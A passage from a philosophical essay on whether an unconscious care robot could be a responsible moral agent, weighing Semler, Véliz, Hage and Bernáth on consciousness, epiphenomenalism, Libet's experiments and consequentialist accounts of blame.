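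None of this obviously requires experience. A nurse can learn from a chart that a patient is in pain, and Semler thinks it matters whether an agent gets the information, not how. Véliz objects that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them. Semler grants that people often feel this, but points out that we also make moral decisions coolly, or against our feelings, and that feelings can mislead us. If we learned that no feeling had influenced someone's careful moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had failed to respond to the reasons.

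Semler gives the example of an unconscious agent that believes it is right to help a stranger and wants to do what is right, so it helps him. Véliz could object that this agent acts for the wrong reason. She accepts Nomy Arpaly's view that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Helping the stranger is presumably right because he needs help. Semler's agent seems to be Huck Finn's opposite, since it cares about doing right but may not care about the stranger. Semler could easily fix the example, because she later says that an unconscious agent could simply want other people to be well off.

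Véliz also worries that a machine can follow only proxies for moral reasons. If a programmer tells it not to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will always be another case she didn't think of. This is a serious problem for a machine that follows a list of rules, but a zombie vaccinates children exactly when we would. It would also get off the foot of someone who was too ill to complain, and it might ignore a complaint it could tell was fake. If a being responds correctly whenever people suffer without crying or cry without suffering, it is hard to maintain that it is really responding to crying. A critic can still raise the separate objection that it doesn't understand what it is responding to.

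Some philosophers require consciousness for moral agency or blame without clearly requiring feeling. Hatcher, in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, argues that people can be blameworthy only for responding to a reason they are conscious of. If this means that the reason must be available to them when they decide, the care robot meets the requirement, because it took account of the minutes it would save. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes bare experience from reflective self-consciousness, in which a subject takes a stand on how things are and revises it in response to reasons. If moral agency requires this kind of reflection, giving the robot a few raw sensations wouldn't make it a moral agent. To use either requirement against the robot, someone would have to show that meeting it requires experience.

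### Understanding why it was wrong

A person could respond correctly to moral reasons by following a rulebook, without understanding why the rules say what they do. Semler agrees that a moral agent needs more than this. To explain what understanding involves, she borrows a list from Hills of six abilities that someone needs in order to understand why something is the case. Applied to the skipped check, they would be the ability to:

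1. follow someone else's explanation of why skipping the check was wrong;
2. explain it in your own words;
3. conclude that skipping it was wrong from the fact that a patient was relying on a promise;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a promised dose of medicine that never comes;
5. give the right reason when someone tells you that skipping the check was wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

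Semler says that none of these abilities requires consciousness, and the robot seems to show at least some of them when it talks to the daughter. But she introduces them as *necessary* for understanding, so the robot could have all six and still lack something else that understanding requires. Semler can't think that fluent explanations are enough, because on her thesis, present-day language models lack moral understanding even though they can explain why it is wrong to break a promise. Presumably she thinks they lack real beliefs and reliable moral competence, and that feelings wouldn't make up for this.

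The list leaves out empathy. Philosophers distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, which involves feeling it with them. The care robot could have cognitive but not affective empathy. As Semler reports, Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires affective empathy, and supports this by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. On her account, psychopaths are good at representing other people's feelings but don't share them, while autistic people share them but find them harder to represent. Jeanette Kennett had earlier used autism to argue that moral agency doesn't require empathy at all.

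Véliz also uses psychopaths as evidence. She says they can report what other people think is right but have no moral convictions of their own, which suggests that general intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. One objection is that psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain. Véliz replies that feeling is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, since an agent may also need moral emotions such as guilt. She adds that psychopaths may feel less than other people, since those who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous.

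Semler offers other explanations. Psychopaths may fully understand morality but not be moved by it, in which case they are just bad moral agents. Or they may fail to be moral agents for some other reason, since they have many problems governing themselves rationally. The evidence she and Véliz cite doesn't settle which explanation is right.

It would be hard to settle the question about zombies with evidence about psychopaths. Psychopaths behave differently from other people as well as feeling differently, which is why psychologists can identify them. A zombie copy of a conscientious nurse behaves exactly as she does, including when she makes amends and takes more care the next time. So even if psychopaths aren't moral agents, we can't tell whether this is because they lack certain feelings or because they lack the self-control and concern for others that usually come with those feelings.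 To find out, we would need a being that had the self-control and concern without the feelings. Semler admits that there are no beings that entirely lack affective empathy but can still represent and reason about how others feel.

### Caring without feeling

Véliz takes her view of moral motivation from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move us to act morally without passions. When we think about doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and we flinch at the thought of badly injuring someone. She quotes David Shoemaker's claim that to an agent with no emotional investment, "all options are on an equal footing".

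Semler points out that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the view that people always act for their own benefit. If people sometimes do the right thing regardless of how it will make them feel, some moral motivation doesn't depend on the prospect of a pleasant feeling. This is true, but it doesn't answer Véliz. A man who jumps into a river to save a child may be moved by a feeling, his fear for the child, even though he isn't trying to get a pleasant one.

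Semler's better reply is that an unconscious agent can have desires, including desires for other people's good. She suggests that it may have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying its own desires gives it no pleasure. If a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, then a robot that reliably goes out of its way to keep patients safe desires their good, and it ranks some of its options above others. Hume himself thought that some passions are calm, and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. He didn't say that anyone could have only unfelt passions, but his theory gives feeling a smaller role in some motives than Véliz suggests.

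Véliz would probably reply that the robot's ranking is still only a list with numbers on it. But this describes how the robot works, and we could describe a nurse's concern for her patients just as unflatteringly, as a pattern of activity in her brain. Véliz needs to explain why feeling turns a ranking into a value. Feeling might matter because it changes what people do, but whether experience has such effects is partly a scientific question. Or it might matter because only a being with feelings can see what is at stake for others, in which case the objection is again about understanding.

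### A sense of what pain is like

Véliz doesn't think a moral agent needs much experience. Someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour. She says it is enough to have "a sense of what pleasure and pain are like". Semler calls this minimum a kernel of experience, and argues against requiring it mainly with examples of people who understand things they haven't gone through. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. A man can understand the moral significance of what women face at work, and we would excuse him too easily if we said he couldn't. We know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

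But the people in these examples have all felt pain and fear at some time. Semler acknowledges this and concedes that her claim about a being with no experience at all is somewhat speculative. The examples show that we can understand far more than we have experienced, but they don't show that we could do so without having experienced anything. You can understand a price in yen without ever having spent any, because you can convert it into a currency you know. It doesn't follow that someone who had never used money could understand it. The octopus example may even support Véliz. We probably take an octopus's suffering seriously because we assume it is at least a little like our own.

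Semler also argues that we don't get our understanding by extrapolating from our own experience. If Mel has been sad and claims that she therefore understands depression, someone with depression could fairly object. This shows that Mel's sadness isn't *sufficient* for understanding depression, but it doesn't count against Véliz's claim, which is only that some experience of that kind is *necessary*.

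Semler then asks her opponents to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt it, and why knowing what pain feels like would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

Véliz could answer that pain is bad because of how it feels. If so, a being that doesn't know how pain feels may know *that* there is a reason not to hurt people without knowing what the reason is. The robot can tell the daughter that falls hurt, which is the right reason, but it has to rely on others for what "hurt" means. Semler cites Lidal Dror's view that what really matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly how it felt. But Dror was writing about whether people can understand oppression they haven't suffered. Those people already know what it is to be hurt, so we can't infer from his view whether the robot could know enough.

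Appealing to how pain feels is a good answer only for acts that are wrong because they hurt. Someone can also do wrong by breaking a promise to a dead friend, rigging a vote or reading a stranger's diary, even if nobody feels worse as a result. The robot could apparently explain what is wrong with each of these acts without knowing what anything feels like. On the ward, it wronged the patient by letting her rely on a promise it had decided not to keep, and it would have wronged her even if she had slept through the night. So even if Véliz's argument shows that the robot can't fully understand how bad it is to break a wrist, the robot may still understand why it should have kept its promise.

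Véliz could say that promises matter only because people have lives that can feel good or bad to them. The robot's ignorance would then affect its understanding of every wrong. But that claim about what makes acts wrong is controversial, and a defender of the robot doesn't have to accept it.

People born unable to feel physical pain are also a problem for Véliz's claim that you need to know pain from experience to understand what it means to inflict it. If such a man breaks someone's arm, we don't excuse him on the grounds that he has never felt anything like it. Véliz could reply that he has felt grief and fear, and that these are painful enough for him to understand, but a broken arm isn't much like grief. He has probably learned more about the pain of a broken arm from watching and listening to people who were hurt than from his own grief or fear.

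We can also imagine two care robots of the same model. During testing, a fault made one of them feel pain for a second, and it can still recall what that was like. Neither has felt anything else, and they have made the same decisions ever since. If a minimal acquaintance with pain is what counts, only the robot that felt pain could understand why it is wrong to hurt a patient. It is hard to believe that one second of pain could make that difference. Véliz could reply that a moral agent has to go on having feelings that move it to act. But then a sense of what pain is like isn't enough, and she has to rely on her claims about motivation.

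### Who has to prove what

Semler describes her conclusion in two ways. The bolder version is that a robot given all the relevant capacities, as far as possible without consciousness, would meet the standards for moral agency. The more cautious version is that she has shifted the burden of proof, though she hasn't shown that consciousness is unnecessary. Those who think it is necessary must now explain why an unconscious being wouldn't properly have the four capacities, or name another capacity that moral agency requires and that depends on consciousness. Her arguments support the cautious version better. Yet she ends by calling views that rule out artificial moral agents for lack of consciousness "untenable", and shifting the burden of proof isn't enough to show that.

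Semler seems right about the burden of proof for intentional action and for responding to reasons. Philosophers have detailed accounts of both that don't mention feeling, so anyone who wants to add it should say what those accounts fail to explain. Moral understanding is different because both sides make claims that need support. Véliz claims that an unconscious moral agent is incoherent, and Semler claims that it is possible. Semler often appeals to the zombie, which uses concepts just as we do, but this helps only if understanding consists in what a being can do, which Véliz denies. Madva made much the same complaint about Levy's zombie argument. So we probably don't yet know whether a being has to feel something to understand harm.

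Arguing capacity by capacity also leaves a small gap, because even if each capacity can exist without experience, it doesn't strictly follow that they can all exist together without it. Nothing in the discussion suggests that they can't, and a zombie would have them all if understanding is functional. But relying on zombies here makes the argument depend on whether they are possible.

If Semler is right, though, she reaches the conclusion of the Extension Argument without its consequentialist premises. She assumes instead that responsibility depends on an agent's capacity to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons. An unconscious robot with that capacity could be responsible for the same kind of reason that a nurse is. She doesn't claim to have proved her assumption, and she calls her account of unconscious responsibility preliminary.

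*Artificial Persons* (2026) builds on her conclusion. It cites her argument alongside other work that doesn't treat consciousness as essential, and then considers only AI systems that it stipulates have no experience. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses whether an AI could have a morality of its own, but leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires consciousness.

Semler has since argued, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, that even if unconscious moral agents existed, we would still have grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions, because such machines would differ from us in their moral status and would have no feelings. A hospital could therefore accept that its robot was responsible for skipping a check and still require a human to decide when to stop a patient's treatment.

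## Does science show that consciousness makes no difference to responsibility?

Semler defends unconscious moral agency one capacity at a time, while Hage offers a more direct argument. He argues that experience as such never affects what anyone does, so it would be strange for responsibility to depend on it. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the care robot could understand pain or deserve guilt, because the nurse's own responsibility doesn't depend on her feelings either. The No Difference Premise gets most of its support from reasoning like this.

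### Hage's reasoning

In *Otonom Aktörlerin Sorumluluğunun Teorik Temelleri* (2021), a Turkish translation of the 2017 article that Bernáth quotes, Hage accepts for the sake of argument that machines have no intentions or will, but argues that their movements belong to the same sort of chain of physical events as ours. When a nurse walks past a patient's door, her muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier events in her brain. Hage thinks science does well by linking physical events only to other physical events, which leaves no causal role for intention and will. He adds that nobody knows how a mental event as such could affect a physical one, and that there is no evidence any ever has.

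The words "as such" limit Hage's claim. He thinks it quite likely that the nurse's intention has a counterpart in her brain, and that this brain state helps to move her legs. He denies only that her experience of the intention contributes anything more.

Hage then argues that the feeling is irrelevant because it is superfluous, and that it is dubious to treat humans and machines differently because of something superfluous. But he also says that whether the difference should still count depends on why we hold people responsible. A feeling that influences nothing seems irrelevant if we hold people responsible in order to influence what they do, but it might still matter if we do it because they deserve it. Hage rejects desert for a separate reason, that nobody could have acted otherwise in the way desert requires. So even on his own account, science alone doesn't establish the No Difference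 Premise, and he also needs a view about what responsibility is for.

### Causal closure and epiphenomenalism

Philosophers call the scientific part of this reasoning causal closure, or the completeness of the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) states it as the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. However far back you trace the causes of the nurse's steps, you never have to mention anything non-physical.

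Closure doesn't yet show that experience does nothing, because an event can have two sufficient causes. Two nurses might press the same alarm button at the same moment, when either could have set it off alone. To get Hage's conclusion, we need two more steps:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Physical effects don't regularly have a second, independent cause as well.
3. Experiences aren't physical.

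Therefore experiences have no physical effects.

The best evidence for the first step is that physics has explained many physical events without needing to add a mental force. This makes the step a well-supported empirical claim, though some philosophers dispute it. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that if closure conflicts with ordinary explanations, such as that you opened the freezer because your ankle hurt, we should give up closure. The second step is popular because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a brain process and a separate mental process both produced the same movement every time anyone acted.

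The argument may prove too much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, the same reasoning may extend to biology, geology and economics. If a headache causes nothing because physics already accounts for its apparent effects, perhaps the same is true of an earthquake or a recession. A defender can answer that an earthquake is just moving rock, whereas a headache is something more than a brain process, but that answer relies on the third step.

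The conclusion is known as epiphenomenalism. The word comes from medicine, where an epiphenomenon was a symptom that accompanied a disease without contributing to it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. T. H. Huxley, who accepted the view in 1874, compared mental events to a steam whistle that does nothing to drive the locomotive. On this view, something in the nurse's brain causes both her guilt and her apology, but the guilt doesn't cause the apology.

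Most people find this absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) suggests that its apparent absurdity may have persuaded more people against the view than any other objection. But causes aren't always obvious. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm without causing it. People who touch a hot stove sometimes pull their hand away before they feel any pain, so the pain can't have caused the movement on those occasions.

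William James pointed out that things that are good for us mostly feel pleasant and things that damage us mostly hurt. If feelings had no effect on behavior, natural selection couldn't have brought this about, because an animal that enjoyed being burned would act the same as one that hated it. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that feelings have no effects, reply that selection works on the brain's reward system, and that pleasure is by definition whatever feeling that system produces when it makes us repeat something. But this reply makes a striking fact about our lives true almost by definition. James's point is at least some evidence that feelings affect behavior, so Hage overstates his case when he says there is none.

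Another problem with Hage's version is that it covers intentions as well as sensations. If the nurse's deliberation doesn't affect what her body does, it is hard to see why anyone should hold her responsible for skipping a check. The argument would then make the robot her equal only by undermining her responsibility. A careful defender should therefore say that beliefs and decisions have effects, and that only the way things feel has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating beliefs and sensations separately anyway, since an argument about pains may not work for beliefs.

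### What happens under each theory of mind

The third step in the argument is the weakest. Many people who find closure convincing do so because they think everything, including experience, is physical. The case for epiphenomenalism starts from dualism, the view that experience is something beyond the physical, but provides no support for that view.

If pain is a kind of brain activity, in the way that water is H₂O, then pain has whatever effects that activity has, and Hage's talk of intentions "as such" no longer applies. On this theory, how the activity feels is one of its physical properties under another name. Hage therefore couldn't object that the activity moves the hand because of its electrical properties and not because of how it feels, since the feeling isn't a separate property that could lack effects. The nurse would then have a state that affects what she does and that the care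 robot lacks.

This removes Hage's reason for the No Difference Premise but doesn't show that the premise is false. An insulin pump is not a pancreas, but it can do part of a pancreas's job. The robot might likewise have some electronic state that plays the role pain or guilt plays in the nurse. Whether that substitute is good enough for responsibility is an ethical question that neither neuroscience nor the identity theory settles.

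Other physicalists think experiences depend entirely on the brain but aren't identical to anything in it, because creatures with very different brains could have the same experience. Hage seems to have this view in mind when he allows, in a note, that brain states may both realise intentions and move muscles. He thinks the intentions would then be superfluous. That's a real worry for this kind of physicalism, but Bernáth points out that the view has able defenders who think mental properties still make a difference. Hage can't claim that science has shown them to be wrong.

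If functionalists are right that experiences are defined by what they do, then experiences must have effects, and a care robot with no experience must lack some function that humans have. That function can't just be making information available throughout the system, because a robot whose record of its promise informed all its planning would then already be conscious, contrary to the stipulation. The functionalist has to find something else that the robot lacks. Lacking the ability to examine and revise its own motives would matter a great deal, as Dennett would agree, but lacking some quirk in how people compare shades of colour wouldn't matter at all. Functionalism therefore can't settle the premise until we know what the missing function is.

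Illusionism is the theory that best supports the No Difference Premise. Keith Frankish, who gave the view its current name, holds that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, although it strongly seems to. When the nurse attends to her own guilt, her brain represents it as having a private, indescribable feel, and Frankish thinks that representation is mistaken. Dennett held a similar view, and described consciousness as a kind of user illusion. If they are right, the robot's lack of phenomenal consciousness can't distinguish it from the nurse, because she lacks it too. Anyone who thinks that nurses are responsible would then have to agree that some beings without phenomenal consciousness are responsible.

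This argument does little to show that the care robot can be responsible. Illusionists still think that people have pains and feel guilty, in the sense that they have complex states that hold their attention, disrupt their plans and seem to them to have a feel. The robot may have no such states. Someone who used to say that the robot can't feel guilt will now make the same argument by saying that it lacks the states we call guilt. Besides, most philosophers of mind reject illusionism.

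Dualists who think that mind and body interact, such as Richard Swinburne, deny closure and hold that experience has effects. So Hage's reasoning works as he intends only if dualism and closure are both true. This combination is awkward for Hage because he takes much of his inspiration from Dennett, a lifelong opponent of dualism.

### Could something with no effects still matter?

Even if epiphenomenalism were true, experience could still matter morally. Imagine that the patient who broke her wrist has a zombie twin in the next bed with an identical fracture. Both groan and ask for morphine, but only one dose is left. If epiphenomenalism is true, the patient's pain has no effect on what she says or does. It is still an excellent reason to give her the morphine, because pain is bad largely for how it feels.

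Bernáth presents Hage's argument as though it ruled this out. On his reading, phenomenal consciousness can't give us a good reason to hold each other responsible, because it is causally inert. But a reason doesn't have to be a cause. For example, the fact that seventeen is prime is a good reason not to try to divide seventeen patients equally among three nurses, even though that fact causes nothing.

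A defender may reply that the morphine example concerns what we owe to patients, while responsibility concerns agents, and that an agent is responsible because of what produces her acts. This is more plausible, but it conflicts with several views from the debate about blame and understanding. If Carlsson is right that being blameworthy means deserving to feel guilty, it matters whether the wrongdoer can feel guilty. Guilt would still hurt even if it caused nothing, so someone could still deserve to feel it. Mele holds that how a person acquired her values can also matter, even though it makes no difference to how she would act now.

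Consciousness could make a difference to moral understanding even if it has no effect on behavior. Chalmers has suggested that when someone thinks about an experience she is having, the experience is part of the thought and doesn't have to cause it. If so, the nurse's concept of pain may contain something that a zombie's doesn't. Véliz could then say that the nurse understands why hurting people is wrong and the zombie doesn't. Véliz would have to give up her claim that feelings move us to act, but she could keep her claim that feelings let us see what is at stake.

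Someone who cares only about results still has to count feelings, even if they have no effect on behavior. Blaming a nurse makes her miserable, a harm that blaming the robot avoids. If anything, this makes blaming the robot easier to justify.

### Libet's experiment

People who say science has shown that consciousness has no effect on what we do often have in mind an experiment by Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983). *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* compared the moment when people first felt they wanted to move with the moment when their brains seemed to start preparing the movement. Hage doesn't mention the experiment, but he cites the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who relied on it when he argued that conscious will is an illusion.

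Each participant watched a spot going round a clock face and made a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. Since it is hard to see in a single recording, the researchers averaged the recordings from a series of 40 movements. In a control test, they tapped participants on the skin at an unpredictable time and asked where the spot had been when they felt it, to find out how badly people misjudged such moments.

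When people had not planned a movement, brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before they moved. They reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before moving, so the brain activity came first by about 350 milliseconds, or about 400 after correcting for errors in judging the time. The order was the same even when people told Libet and colleagues that all 40 movements had come to them spontaneously.

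Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act. Haggard and Libet later set out a bolder inference. If the conscious intention had come before the readiness potential, it could have started the preparation. Since it came afterwards, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. (Libet himself thought that people still had time to veto the movement, so he left consciousness some work to do.)

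The bolder inference is invalid as it stands. An intention can be an effect of earlier brain activity and also cause the movement, as a falling domino is knocked over by one domino and knocks over the next. Alfred Mele made a related criticism, probably the most influential philosophical reply. He distinguishes an urge or preparation to act from a decision to act. The activity at 550 milliseconds might be a growing urge that people often resist, with the decision coming later, at about the time they report it. Mele also notes that people take roughly a quarter of a second to move in response to a signal, so it would be odd if a decision to move *now* needed more than half a second to reach the hand.

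In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned whether the readiness potential reflects preparation. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. They proposed that if someone is weakly inclined to move but has no reason to move at any particular moment, the movement happens when random drift carries the activity over a threshold. Researchers then align their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. This selects only stretches in which the activity was about to cross the threshold, so the average slopes upwards even if the brain was not preparing to move.

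*Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* reports that the model satisfactorily fit brain recordings from tasks of this sort. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, refined the model by using more realistic noise, in which activity wanders gradually instead of jumping from one instant to the next. On this account, the decision occurs when activity crosses the threshold. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts that crossing about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of the decision. This would remove most of Libet's gap.

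According to *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects and what role it plays in starting a movement. The study concludes that the early part of the signal doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. This fits both the random-drift account and the older idea of unconscious preparation. So we can say at most that Libet's finding no longer clearly shows what he thought it showed.

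Even if Libet was right, his experiment would show when people become aware of a decision, not whether a being that was never aware of anything could make one. His volunteers were conscious throughout. They had listened to instructions and agreed to follow them, and *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that they had consciously decided to move their fingers before the readiness potential began. On this view, only their awareness of the exact moment came late. They also had nothing at stake and no reason to move at one moment rather than another, whereas a nurse deciding whether to skip a check has reasons on both sides and may think about them for several minutes.

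It is also odd to use this evidence to show that experience has no effects, because Libet's timings depend on what people said about their experience. If experience has no effects, it didn't affect their reports, and a zombie in the same laboratory would have given identical ones. An epiphenomenalist can reply that the reports are still reliable, because the brain activity that causes the experience also causes the report. But she has to assume this connection, because no experiment of Libet's kind could detect its absence.

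### Would the same reasoning abolish experience?

Bernáth shows how odd this reasoning is by rewriting Hage's paragraph. Hage says that physical science leaves no room for mental phenomena to *intervene* and that nobody knows how they could affect anything. In Bernáth's version, physical science leaves no room for mental phenomena to *emerge*, and nobody knows how the brain could give rise to them. This version seems as well supported as Hage's. So if Hage's reasons show that experience has no effects, they also show that it doesn't exist.

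Hage would naturally reply that we know experience exists because we have it. Bernáth answers that the same first-person evidence shows that experience has effects. When you hit your finger with a hammer, it is obvious to you that the feeling of pain helps make you pull your hand back.

The two cases differ. You can be about as certain that you are in pain as you can be of anything. But when you say the pain *made* you move, you are making a claim about causes, and the hot stove shows that such claims can be wrong even when they seem obvious. Closure also gives an argument against mental effects, since they would compete with physical causes. It gives no such argument against the existence of experience, because an experience with no effects wouldn't compete with physical causes. Hage can therefore accept introspection as evidence for pain and distrust it as evidence for what pain does.

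Bernáth could press him further. If pain has no effects, Hage's pain doesn't cause his belief that he is in pain, and it is hard to see how introspection could then give him knowledge of it. This is the most serious objection to epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists can reply, as they did about Libet's volunteers, that a common cause makes our beliefs match our experiences. That reply may work, but it depends on a good deal of philosophical theory, so anyone who relies on it can no longer claim to be just following the science.

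A bolder defender of the Extension Argument might accept Bernáth's conclusion and deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, as Frankish does. Bernáth thinks this would ruin the rest of the argument. Under its other premises, we should consider whether blaming machines has good results, but he argues that no result is good or bad without pleasure and suffering.

He is right about one familiar kind of consequentialism. If the only good is pleasure and pleasure is a feeling, a world without feelings contains nothing worth promoting. Hage is close to this position, because he says in a note that he is a kind of utilitarian and that the purposes of responsibility serve to maximise happiness. If he means felt happiness, he can't deny that feelings exist without undermining those purposes. But not all hedonists think pleasure is a feeling. Fred Feldman treats it as an attitude of being pleased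 *that* something is so, which needn't have any particular feel.

Bernáth also considers the view that results are good when they satisfy people's preferences. He finds it hard to see how this could matter "if satisfying a preference is never satisfactory". This confuses satisfying a preference with satisfying the person who has it. A man who wants his daughter to recover gets what he wants if she recovers, even if he dies before he hears about it. Many people think this is good for him, and that a wife whose husband deceives her all her life is worse off than she believes. Preference theories became popular partly because they allow for such cases. G. E. Moore went further and thought a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either.

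So consequentialists would still have something to value. But these examples leave one of Bernáth's points unanswered. The father and the wife both have experiences, and perhaps their preferences matter only because of that. The examples show that things other than experiences can be good, but not that anything could be good in a world without experience. François Kammerer has called this the normative challenge for illusionism, and illusionists are still working on it. Their natural answer is that suffering matters because of the desperation, the ruined plans and the overwhelming wish for it to stop, not because of a supposed inner feel.

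If, as that answer implies, thwarted preferences are bad whether or not anyone feels them, and the care robot has preferences about its round, then frustrating it is bad too. People could wrong the robot after all, and the hospital would have to include its interests when working out whether blaming robots did more good than harm.

### Trusting some moral intuitions and not others

Bernáth also criticizes how the premises fit together. Most people have the intuition that a being that can't feel anything can't be blamed, or can't see why cruelty is wrong. Defenders of the Extension Argument say that science discredits this intuition, but they also ask us to accept two consequentialist premises that rest on moral intuitions fewer people share. They can't rely on moral intuition for these premises if it is untrustworthy, and if it is trustworthy, they can't easily dismiss the common intuition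 about consciousness.

Bernáth considers three replies a defender might make. One is that science supports the consequentialist premises too. Bernáth finds this hopeless, and he is surely right. A hospital might learn from surveys whether blaming robots prevents falls, but it could not learn from them whether preventing falls is enough to make a robot responsible.

Another defence, that the consequentialist premises have stronger moral support than the intuition about consciousness, is also hard to believe. Few people judge a nurse's responsibility by the good that blaming her would do, and many would think it unfair to blame her on that basis alone. Bernáth needs only the claim that the consequentialist premises are no more secure than the intuition they are supposed to replace, and he doesn't claim that these objections are decisive.

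He thinks the most promising defence treats science as a defeater. We generally trust our eyes, but we stop trusting them about a stick in water once we know how water bends light. Perhaps we can similarly trust our moral intuitions in general, except where science gives us a specific reason not to. On this view, science defeats the intuition about consciousness but not the consequentialist ones, so the premises no longer conflict.

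Bernáth replies that the science would have to be extremely solid to overturn a strong intuition, and that it isn't, because there are serious defences of mental causation and serious criticisms of the experiments. That is fair, but able opponents alone don't show that a claim is weak, since almost every claim in philosophy has some.

A more basic problem with the defeater is that it targets the wrong belief. Optics explains why the stick looks bent when it isn't. Epiphenomenalism would show that guilt has no effects, but most of the intuitions at issue aren't about guilt's effects. Someone who thinks that a cruel person deserves to feel terrible isn't predicting what feeling terrible will do. The exception is Bernáth's own claim that blame works by changing behaviour through painful emotions. If feelings have no effects, blame never works that way on anyone, and this version of the objection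 to blaming robots would fail.

Defenders of the Extension Argument could also set aside what consciousness does and ask where our intuitions about it come from, a defence Bernáth doesn't discuss. Philosophers call this debunking. If we would have ended up with a belief whether or not it was true, our having it is poor evidence for it. The Extension Argument needs *selective* debunking, which applies this reasoning to some moral intuitions but not others.

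Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have used the method to defend consequentialism. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people, but acceptable to pull a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, and found that cases of hands-on harm tended to produce more activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer suggests that we evolved an emotional reaction against close-up violence because, for most of human history, all violence happened at close range. He thinks we should discount that reaction and keep the simpler thought that five deaths are worse than one.

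Greene makes a similar case against our taste for retribution. An angry urge to make cheats suffer would have helped our ancestors by discouraging cheating, so we would have inherited it whether or not anyone deserved to suffer. Because every wrongdoer our ancestors met could feel pain, they could not have learned from experience to separate being blameworthy from being able to suffer. When we recoil from blaming a robot that feels nothing, we may be applying an old habit to a case it doesn't suit.

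This is a better defence than the three Bernáth considers, because it doesn't depend on closure, Libet's experiments or any theory of mind. It also directly addresses his example of the calm wrongdoer, whom we want to feel worse. It is less effective against the argument from moral reasons. Véliz claims that you can't see why pain matters if you have never felt any. That is a claim about understanding, and it's not clear how a story about our ancestors would explain it away.

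Selim Berker has argued that the science in such arguments gives their conclusions little support. Brain scans may show that our reactions depend on whether the violence is close up, but not that closeness is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer have to rely on another moral intuition for that. The same problem arises with the robot. Evolution may explain why we connect blame with the capacity to suffer, but only someone who already thinks the connection irrelevant will take this as a reason to drop it. We could also have come to connect the two because only beings that can suffer deserve blame.

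Guy Kahane objects that debunking arguments are hard to apply selectively. The belief that pain is bad has as obvious an evolutionary explanation as any moral belief. Creatures that hated pain survived, and they would have done so whether or not pain was bad in any deeper sense. A consequentialist who rejects retribution on these grounds may also have to reject her reason for caring about results. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have replied that evolution can't explain the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since creatures that cared as much about strangers as about their own children would have left fewer descendants. But as Kahane points out, that principle requires only that we share our concern equally. We still need beliefs like the one about pain to know what is good for anyone.

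If our wish to see wrongdoers suffer is only a useful inheritance, the debunker is left with the sceptic's version of parity, in which the nurse deserves hostile blame no more than the robot does. Debunking a rival intuition doesn't show that usefulness is enough to make either of them responsible.

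## If blaming machines did good, would that make them responsible?

In 1961, J. J. C. Smart gave a well-known defence of blame based on its results. He imagines a schoolboy, Tommy, who hasn't done his homework. If Tommy is too stupid to do it, threatening him would be silly, because threats won't make him cleverer. If he is lazy, a threat may well get the homework done. Smart thought this difference was the sensible part of the claim that a lazy boy is responsible and a stupid one isn't. On this view, Tommy's responsibility doesn't depend on whether he could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances, a freedom Hage thinks nobody has.

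Smart knew that people usually mean more than this when they blame someone. He distinguished blame from "dispraise", which is only a kind of grading, as when we call a horse slow. He thought blame added a confused idea of free will, and he wanted us to keep the grading and any threats and rewards that work. All of this could apply to the care robot. The hospital can grade it as unreliable, and if the robot takes complaints into account, as Hage's imagined program does, threats will work on it much as they do on Tommy. But the Extension Argument is meant to show more than this, because Bernáth defines responsibility by the hostile kind of blame that Smart distrusted.

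Dennett's defence in *Elbow Room* starts from the fact that any finite mind will sometimes make mistakes. In a passage that Bernáth quotes, he says it is wise to limit the damage by holding people responsible "somewhat arbitrarily" and making sure they know it in advance. We don't look too closely into how far each person made herself what she is. People then take fewer risks with their own characters, and anyone who still does wrong has lost a gamble and shouldn't object to the penalty.

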